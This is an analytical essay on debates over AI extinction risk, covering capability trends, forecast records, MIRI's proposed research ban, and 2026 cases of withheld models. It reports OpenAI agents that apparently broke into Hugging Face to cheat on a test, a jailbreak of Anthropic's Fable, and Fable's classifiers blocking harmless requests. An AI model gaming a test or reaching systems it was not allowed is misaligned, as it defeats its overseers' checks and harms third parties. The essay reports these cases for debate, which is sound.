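Surveys are better evidence of how common the worry is. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest, which questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. More than half did in the 2024 survey of conference presenters that Astral Codex Ten cites. The higher share might reflect a small rise in worry or a different question put to different people.

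The same surveys give reasons not to rely on these numbers. Grace's respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend, and people whose answers depend this much on phrasing have probably not worked out a forecast. The previous survey, a year earlier, had put the date for tasks at 2060.

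In a smaller survey published in 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI professionals about their reasons. They fell roughly into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, much like the division between design and emergence on the podcast. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least familiar with such ideas tended to worry least. Believers can explain this by saying that the calm ones have not met the argument, while sceptics can answer that the people who study an alarming idea are mostly those who already found it alarming. Separating these explanations would require teaching the argument to a random half of a group of researchers and checking whether their estimates changed.

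All three surveys predate the events of 2026, so they can't show whether those events changed opinion in the field. But the two sides disagree about questions concerning AI systems themselves, and there is now some direct evidence on three of those questions.

### How fast is ability growing?

The best-known measure comes from METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic in the autumn. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

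METR's first estimate of the doubling time was seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post written after METR revised its figures in early 2026, described the change as a rise from about threefold to about tenfold growth a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large part of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. By November there was no sign of a slowdown, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

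The difference matters to anyone counting on having time to add safeguards. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach that length around September 2028 at the current rate, and in the middle of 2030 at the old rate. Both dates depend on the trend continuing, and nobody knows whether it will.

The measurements are very noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for one model ran from 5 hours to 66. The tasks also have answers a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on that kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration from about 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, but warned that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people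 sharing METR's chart as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, but results on software tasks are weak evidence for that.

The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which uses data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff work with AI. Their real work was messier than the benchmarks, and the tasks that AI could finish were much shorter. In OpenAI's internal work, the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

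By contrast, METR's review of Anthropic found that progress had sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very unsure of that number. It was confident only that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review.

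This is the closest thing so far to evidence of recursive self-improvement, although Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and does little research on its own. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He concedes that anyone looking only at public models could reasonably have denied that progress was speeding up, because the case for acceleration depends on models Anthropic has not released. METR's index, like its time horizons, covers tasks that are easy to check.

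Naam and METR were looking at different companies, and Anthropic has not published data like OpenAI's, so both could be right about what they measured. Believers can reasonably conclude that the years of gradual improvement sceptics expect are running out, at least in software and mathematics, though it is also fair to reply that work in a laboratory, factory or army is more like the messy work Naam looked at than METR's tidy tasks. That reply would be much weaker if the horizon for ordinary work inside AI companies also began doubling every few months. If that horizon stayed nearly flat through 2027 while benchmark scores kept rising tenfold, believers should move their predicted dates much later.

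### How have the forecasts done?

Past forecasts help check whose picture of AI is more accurate. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and their forecasts were always too low. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

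The sceptical forecasters in the Institute's earlier work have a similar record. The Forecasting Research Institute says that a large tournament it ran on threats to humanity in the summer of 2022 first showed how widely specialists and superforecasters disagreed. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters gave only a 9.7% probability to results on AI benchmarks that had occurred by 2025. The specialists also underestimated progress, but by less.

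The record of *AI 2027* is more mixed than its admirers or critics usually acknowledge. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project checked it against events and found that measured progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace it described. By then, the project's forecasters had already moved their own predicted dates later by some years. On 10 November 2026, they moved them much earlier. All the forecasters who wrote that update now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave even odds of its arriving before 2029.

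Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. METR had reported the same about Anthropic five days earlier, so the new dates should not count as separate confirmation of METR's finding. Dates that move years later and back again within about a year are also not very reliable, even if each move was a reasonable response to the news.

Believers can fairly conclude from this that people who expected fast progress understood the technology better than those who did not, and deserve more of a hearing about what comes next. Sceptics who based a tiny estimate of risk on slow progress should reconsider it. But all the forecasts scored so far concern test results, revenue or the speed of research. Nobody has a record of predicting when a capable AI would turn on people or whether it would succeed, and company heads who were nearly right about revenue may know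 nothing about either question.

The prediction for 2027 is a good test of the believers' model of self-improvement. If human researchers are still clearly better at running AI research when the year ends, the model will have failed at its first dated step. But the prediction makes an exception for a deliberate slowdown, which could spoil the test because OpenAI and Anthropic have both already delayed some training. The forecasters could prevent this by saying now how long a delay must be to count.

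### Do systems act against their makers' wishes?

The most telling case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were apparently trying to cheat on a test broke into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI asked for this, so the incident shows that AI systems can do things their makers don't want. It also resembles, on a small scale, what MIRI says training will produce. OpenAI wanted agents that could do the work the test measured, but these agents behaved as if they wanted a high score. A believer may reasonably add that this happened at one of the richest and most experienced labs, and that an outsider noticed it first.

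A sceptic can accept all this and still see the break-in as a failure of supervision, since the agents were only trying to get a better score. It also did not end in disaster. Other people discovered it, and OpenAI could then study what went wrong, which is how LeCun expects AI to become safe.

We can also learn almost nothing from one incident about how often such things happen. When a company runs 10,000 agents at once, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, even very rare misbehaviour will turn up. It would be more useful to know how many breakouts occur per million runs, and whether that rate rises or falls with each new generation of models. If stronger models broke out less often, including in tests they could not recognise as tests, believers would have good reason to lower their estimates. The sceptics' position would be hard to defend if a system in ordinary use hid from its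 operators or resisted correction after its task was over, when there was no score left to gain.

The 2023 participants considered something close to this when they asked whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown by 2030. The July agents did gain access to computers that were not theirs. But the 2023 question was about what a model is able to do, and Soares and LeCun disagree mainly about what it would choose to do once it could get away with it. Good behaviour in tests cannot settle that disagreement, for the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give, so researchers would need a reliable way to identify a model's goals from its inner workings.

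## Proposals to restrict AI research and publication

Some people think the danger from AI is too great to wait for better evidence. They want governments to stop certain kinds of AI research, and some would make it illegal to publish the results. Critics say that believing AI could cause human extinction leads naturally to such demands to restrict knowledge. We can test this charge by looking at what doomers have proposed.

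### Who makes the charge

Brian Chau, a writer who later led a group that lobbied against AI regulation, made the charge in *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, published in From the New World. He was attacking a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which suggested that governments set safety standards for frontier models and consider requiring licences. The paper describes three problems that make these models hard to regulate, and Chau calls all of them synonyms for freedom. One is proliferation, which means that dangerous models tend to spread once somebody releases or steals them. Chau restates this as people having a First Amendment right to share machine learning.

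His title goes well beyond his evidence. He concedes that the plan targets AI and chip companies and leaves ordinary users alone. Governments also license airlines without being totalitarian. He makes a better point when he predicts that regulators will gain control of the companies and then use them to censor individuals, as he believes happened on social media.

A September 2026 essay in The Dossier extends the charge to the whole movement. Its writer thinks most doomers are sincere, but argues that they all believe they should be in charge and want to decide in advance the acceptable ways "to research, write, code, and think". The essay cites no proposal that would give them this power. Its main evidence is an analogy with social media companies, which began by policing misinformation and, in the writer's view, ended up running a censorship regime.

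*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) develops the same analogy. It comes from the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. The paper's main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's account without banning it, such as delaying his posts by seven days. In 2023 he joined a committee that advised OpenAI on grants for public participation in setting rules for AI. His record is a fair reason to ask who decides what a chatbot may say about politics, but it has little to do with extinction, since the grants concerned matters like how AI assistants should handle public figures and disputed opinions.

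All three of these sources are partisan, but less partisan people share some of the worry. FIRE (2026), a civil liberties group that defends speakers of all parties, introduced a panel on AI regulation by warning that government power over speech "only ever expands". That claim is too strong, since the United States treated encryption software as a weapon for decades but had lifted most of its restrictions by 2000.

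### What MIRI's draft agreement would forbid

The best evidence for the charge is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025), published two years after Chau wrote. It contains fifteen draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, perhaps for decades. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors all work for MIRI. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

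The draft limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The last column of the table shows how long a training run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares the computing power of these 16 chips to that of a well-funded university lab. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than that in a monitored facility.

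| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques | A week to two years |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned | Over two years |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, over 10²³ operations | Banned | Over ten weeks |

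These limits would not work for long on their own, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations when governments signed the agreement would need only 10²² a little over four years later. Anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could then train it in a week without telling anybody. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers. The drafters think this might be impossible and would certainly be wrong, so they would rather restrict the research.

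*Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the same reason and points out that one 2017 paper started the boom in language models. That paper introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all of them use. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it saved about two years' worth of computing in one step.

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts knowledge directly. It covers improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities "toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computing it needs. It also covers methods for training a model across scattered sites, and better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. An international office would classify such research as "controlled", which would be allowed under monitoring, or "banned". Governments would have to prevent banned research,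 and could not assist it by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or in several other ways.

The clause's references to "teaching" and "publishing" support much of what the critics say. The clause is addressed to governments, but the drafters suggest that countries could begin enforcing it at home by targeting publication and funding. The book's website is more explicit, proposing to make it "illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms" and estimating that this would deter perhaps 99.9% of people.

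It is unclear how much knowledge the ban would cover. An earlier version of *Article VIII* on the same website restricted any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient. It also restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November text is narrower. It adds the qualifiers "significantly" and "dramatically", and it restricts other kinds of AI only if they lead towards superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues still write in their commentary that the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Officials who followed the commentary could ban a good deal of ordinary computer science. Soon after publication, one of the drafters conceded that they had no good answers yet about the article's details.

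Article VIII explicitly allows research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and climate models, as long as it does not advance general abilities. The office could also exempt training runs, even those above the ceiling, for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology. People could publish freely on all of this and on everything outside AI.

Existing open-weight models would stay in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and anyone could download many of them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, had taken about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from running such models but can stop them from making large changes. Nobody could legally train a successor of the same size without an exemption.

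### Who would decide

The Research Controls division of a new international body would set the boundary between allowed and banned research. Researchers could ask the division to clarify or change a boundary, but the draft gives them no right of appeal, and its dispute procedure is only for governments. If delay would pose a security risk, the body's director could immediately widen a ban for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China.

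The Council acts only by consensus, so either country could block the other from widening or relaxing the bans. If American scientists found that a banned line of research was harmless, the Chinese government could keep it banned. Scientists in Norway or Brazil would have no representative on the Council.

Other countries could not easily avoid these rulings. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. If credible evidence showed that any country, even a non-signatory, was working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, members could sabotage its projects or, as a last resort, bomb its AI hardware. The draft requires such attacks to be proportionate and to stop once the threat is over.

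### How officials would watch researchers

Officials can find a large data centre by its size and electricity use, but these signs would not reveal research done on a few chips. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half of the innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The proposed agreement would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored. Researchers usually need many more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale, so monitoring hardware would catch some projects at that stage, but officials would have to watch the researchers themselves to catch them earlier.

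Article IX of the draft would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise anyone who did banned work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Anyone who made a banned discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel so that officials could contain it. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

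In the 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 methods that might help, without endorsing all of them. Some are mild, such as rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. Others include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, phone-free workplaces, lie detectors and undercover stings. High-risk researchers might have to register their plans before starting, and submit controlled work for review before publishing it. Scher says penalties could plausibly include prison, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

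Once AI models are good enough to do research themselves, someone could do banned work by asking a chatbot. Scher therefore considers having software screen everything people type into AI systems and everything the systems produce, which would affect almost everyone who uses AI. Scher wants humans to review only what the software flags. AI companies already run filters of this kind on their own services to catch people seeking help with weapons, but a system that has to satisfy inspectors from two rival governments would be quite different.

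Scher warns that methods like these could serve "political repression, suppression of legitimate research, surveillance overreach", and hopes that later researchers will design safeguards. The people who have thought hardest about enforcing a research ban therefore take this part of the critics' charge seriously. They also see the ban as a way to avoid surveillance of home computers. It might achieve that, but it would mean close surveillance of thousands of scientists and perhaps automatic screening of everyone else's conversations with AI.

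### Information hazards and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who stated the orthogonality thesis, also supplied much of the theory behind proposals to restrict knowledge. His *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to a dangerous fact that is already public. Yudkowsky did roughly this when he deleted Roko's post.

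In these terms, the parameters of a powerful model are a data hazard, and a more efficient way to train one is closer to an idea hazard. Restrictions on ideas are harder to enforce, because a company can guard a huge file of parameters, but an employee can leave with an idea in their head. Scher similarly argues that the secrets behind AI algorithms are often small and hard to protect.

Bostrom also listed an "artificial intelligence hazard", according to the table in LessWrong Wiki's *Information hazard*. He meant the danger from a clever program itself rather than from papers about it. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information tend to be so large, so his classification is not an argument for censorship.

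His later paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) goes much further. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, some people would want to use one, and no police force today could stop them all. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become almost certain unless civilisation changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people or a lasting fall of at least half in the world's economic output, so it need not mean extinction.

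Bostrom considers four solutions, according to The Next Web (2019). Humanity could restrict technological development, ensure that few people have destructive motives, police people closely enough to stop anyone from using the weapon, or establish effective global governance. As an example of what such policing might require, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour.

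Bostrom argued that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason in favour of surveillance, but that other reasons may outweigh it. He wrote that a vulnerable world would need "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance", and he thought it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also discussed the danger that these measures could protect a despotic government from its own people, or leave the whole world under a single government that went wrong. Even so, critics often present the panopticon as his plan. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacks it as though he had recommended it without reservation. When a reader objected, the essay's author admitted to having been "a little sloppy".

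The critics still have a point about how people use the argument. A reader who remembers Bostrom's panopticon but forgets his reservations could use the paper to justify watching everyone. The paper also gives no estimate of how likely a black ball is, so a government cannot use it to decide how much liberty to give up for protection from one.

MIRI's draft is milder than the panopticon because frontier AI is not yet like Bostrom's example of a bomb that anyone can make at home. Training it takes thousands of rare chips, so governments can mostly monitor the chips. If research made training a thousand times cheaper, AI would become much more like the bomb, so MIRI wants to stop that research before this happens.

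### What American law allows

In the United States, a ban on publishing research would run into the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A treaty would not get around this, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that the government cannot use an international agreement to escape constitutional limits.

Chau is right that American courts have treated computer code as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he would need an arms export licence. Bernstein sued, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects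 code. But a third, in 2001, let the government restrict a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the restriction targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

Under that reasoning, a limit on training runs is easier to defend than a limit on papers, because training a model is an action and not mainly an explanation. Courts have not settled whether a model's parameters count as speech. A ban on publishing an algorithm would be the hardest to defend. American courts presume that any order forbidding publication in advance is unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

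The main exception is nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" to include "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", except what officials chose to release. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent for Article VIII.

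The government tried to enforce the "born secret" rule against the press in 1979. *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, reasoning that if he wrongly allowed it and it led to nuclear annihilation, "the right to publish becomes moot". Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article came out. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

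This case supports both sides. It shows that fear of annihilation can lead an American official to silence a writer, as critics say. The judge's reasoning was a clear example of the high-stakes argument. The case also shows how hard it is to keep an idea secret once one outsider has worked it out, and no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the help of the article.

The US government would have some easier legal ways to slow AI research. It could stop funding the research or require licences to share technology with foreigners, even those in the United States. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can also forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications, and it has issued hundreds of such orders about cryptography. However, most AI researchers do not apply for a patent before they post a paper, so these orders would not cover most of what MIRI wants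 to stop.

### Would secrecy protect mistakes?

The strongest objection to a research ban is that it would make mistakes harder to find, including mistakes in the ban itself. If, as Popper argued, people learn by criticising one another's ideas, they will learn more slowly when officials decide who may see those ideas. A regulator might misjudge how much computing is dangerous, or ban a method that would have made AI safer. Outside experts would normally point out such errors in print, but some could not do so without publishing banned research.

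MIRI has tried to allow for error. The new international body would test permitted models to see whether its limits were still right, and members would review the whole agreement every three years. But the test results would be secret unless the director thought releasing them might reduce the chance of extinction, so the public would have to trust the officials who set the limits.

Safety research would probably suffer too, because it is hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. For example, Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. It was meant to get AI to do what people want, and it then turned language models into useful products. Under Article VIII, it might well have counted as a significant improvement to general-purpose AI. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general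 system to study and worked mostly on theory. MIRI itself thinks its theoretical programme failed.

Supporters of the ban can reply that people would still be free to study every existing model, including ones far more capable than GPT-3. MIRI also thinks that learning to control a superintelligence will take a long time, so it would accept slower work in exchange for having decades to do it. That trade is reasonable if the alternative is almost certain death, but someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects most of the useful lessons to come from stronger models may think the ban could prevent research that would lower the risk.

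The other major objection is that the ban would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues accept that it creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This worry is serious, but it fits poorly with MIRI's own view that nobody who builds superintelligence with current methods will control it. People who expect alignment to be fairly easy are the most likely to fear a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, but they also have the least reason to want a research ban.

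Supporters also argue that countries have restricted dangerous science before and remained free. The United States has kept nuclear secrets since 1946 without becoming a dictatorship. But nuclear secrecy worked mainly alongside control of uranium and plutonium, which are rare and hard to produce. Secrecy alone did not stop the Soviet Union, which had help from spies, from testing a bomb in 1949. Scher and colleagues write that precedents show a measure can be adopted, but not that it will work.

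Biology offers a less strict model for restricting research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes. Within a few years, further work showed that the risks were lower than they had feared, and officials relaxed the rules. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Some months later, the board dropped its objections to revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both in 2012.

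In both cases the restrictions were narrow, and people could remove them once they knew more. MIRI's ban would be harder to reverse, because most of the evidence that a line of AI research is safe would come from doing that research. The conditions the drafters suggest for ending the halt include a years-long record of success in the alignment field, and two governments would have to agree that the conditions had been met.

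Supporters can answer the charge of authoritarianism by appealing to democratic consent. Parliaments could debate the agreement before joining, and a public that knowingly voted to forbid some research would not be living under tyranny. That answer is good at the time of signing but weaker afterwards, because the Executive Council could amend the agreement by its own consensus, without the other members' approval. Voters in a small democracy might agree to ban one kind of research and later find that the United States and China had banned several more.

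On balance, the charge that doomerism leads to restrictions on knowledge is true of MIRI in an important respect. Its staff have argued that the danger of extinction justifies banning the publication and teaching of some ideas and having officials monitor the people who have them. But they list the plan's drawbacks, would leave most research and all existing models alone, and want public agreement first. "Totalitarianism" is the wrong word for that, though the ban's limits are so vague that a government that wanted to suppress research could easily use it to do so.

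### What others who fear extinction want instead

MIRI's position is unusual even among people who think the danger is grave. Its drafters call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and discuss several rival plans from people who share much of their concern. One is licensing, as in the paper that Chau attacked. Another is to build defences early, as Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023. He wants to speed up protective technologies, such as better security software and early detection of epidemics, while keeping power spread out. Others propose that countries develop advanced AI together, so that none of them needs to race.

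Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan would slow the use of new models in research but would not ban publishing papers. Scott Alexander also wants a slowdown, through an international agreement.

Supporters of a "controlled takeoff" hold the position closest to MIRI's. They also want governments to control the supply of chips and end the race between labs. But they would then keep building stronger systems, up to the most capable ones people could confidently control, and use them to speed up safety research. One of them argued in reply to the draft that banning AI research would greatly harm alignment work, and that time is only one of the things researchers need. He also said that agreements often broke down when he and his colleagues simulated long halts in war games. MIRI's supporters answer that an AI able to do the hardest safety research would already be too dangerous to trust.

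MIRI has also looked at gradual approaches. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes a path that starts with the United States and China sharing information, but it advises against smaller first steps that would let AI research continue, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

Much of this disagreement depends on how long a slowdown has to last. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a given model will need a ninth as much computing after a two-year delay. Governments could probably adjust their limits to keep up, so Amodei, who thinks even a year or two would help, can leave published research alone. Over twenty years, the same trend would cut the requirement by a factor of more than three billion. Nobody knows whether the trend could continue that long, but anyone who wants to halt AI for decades has to stop the research, find a way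 to monitor ordinary computers, or hope that the trend ends by itself.

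## Who has withheld AI models and findings, and on what grounds

No government has adopted MIRI's draft agreement, so it has not stopped anyone from publishing. But companies and governments have withheld AI models and findings several times since 2019. These cases test one version of the charge, that talk of doom has already caused restrictions.

### GPT-2 and the threat to classify mathematics

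In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose, but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It said people might use the complete model to write fake news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse, and did not give extinction as a reason. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

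OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for almost nine months in 2019, which probably prevented very little. In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own replica, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay mainly hurt outside researchers, who could not study the original's faults in the meantime. OpenAI later became far more secretive. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, citing both competition and safety.

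In December 2024 Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss, on the podcast *Honestly*, that Biden administration officials had met with him that spring and told him not to fund AI start-ups. He said their reason was that the government would work with two or three large companies. He objected that nobody could lock down AI when people teach its mathematics everywhere. By his account, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI, though it never did.

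Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, has backed his account, but the two men share an interest in the subject, and both endorsed Donald Trump that summer. Andreessen did not name the officials, and no memo or recording has come out. American law treats nuclear weapons data as "born secret", so an official could well have made the comparison. Perhaps somebody made a threat in a meeting, but nobody classified any mathematics, and the administration's written policies were less restrictive than the alleged threat. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, and an export rule of January 2025 covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones.

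### Anthropic's limits on its own models

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and let only selected organisations use it, citing the risk of cyberattacks. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, executives said Mythos could breach strong security, and pointed to researchers who had used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. Through Project Glasswing, the selected organisations could find and fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Some critics saw the decision as marketing, but the vulnerabilities gave Anthropic a reason for the restriction that was unrelated to extinction.

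The public waited two months for a model of this class. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. They are the same model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the limit would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

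Anthropic's restrictions on its Fable model also affected scientists. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* describes a user who was refused an answer about mitochondria. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, could not get an answer even to "hello", and suspected his earlier chats about biology were the reason. He called it a nightmare that one company could decide which questions people may ask. Anthropic, whose concern was biological weapons, said it had to be overly conservative at first to keep malicious people from doing very risky research. It promised biologists a version without these limits.

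Anthropic also made Fable worse at helping people develop frontier language models, out of a fear close to the doomers' own. Days before the launch, it had published an essay about AI that builds AI, which it thought might increase the risk of people losing control. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that in the essay Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, though it would not pause alone. Loss of control is the step before extinction in the doomers' argument, so the limit on Fable is the clearest case of a company restricting knowledge because of the danger they describe.

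At first Anthropic hid the limit, so a user who asked for help with such work would get weaker answers without being told. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called this "anti-science" in remarks that Fortune (2026) collected. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopoly. Within about a day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible, but not to remove it. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argued that the company should have arranged unrestricted access for academics and people at nonprofits from the start.

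Ball had a point. Anthropic went on using Claude to build its own next models, and a company that limits others while exempting itself is behaving as we would expect if its safety concerns were a pretext. Anthropic could answer that it can supervise its own researchers but not strangers. That would justify some limit, but it does not explain the concealment, which could have spoiled the work of honest researchers who did not know that the model was being made to underperform.

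### The export controls of June 2026

The government imposed the restriction with the widest effect. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access Mythos or Fable. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

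Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that officials reportedly feared Chinese access to Mythos, and that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alarmed them.

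In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used that power to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. These accounts mention cyberattacks, weapons law and China, but not extinction.

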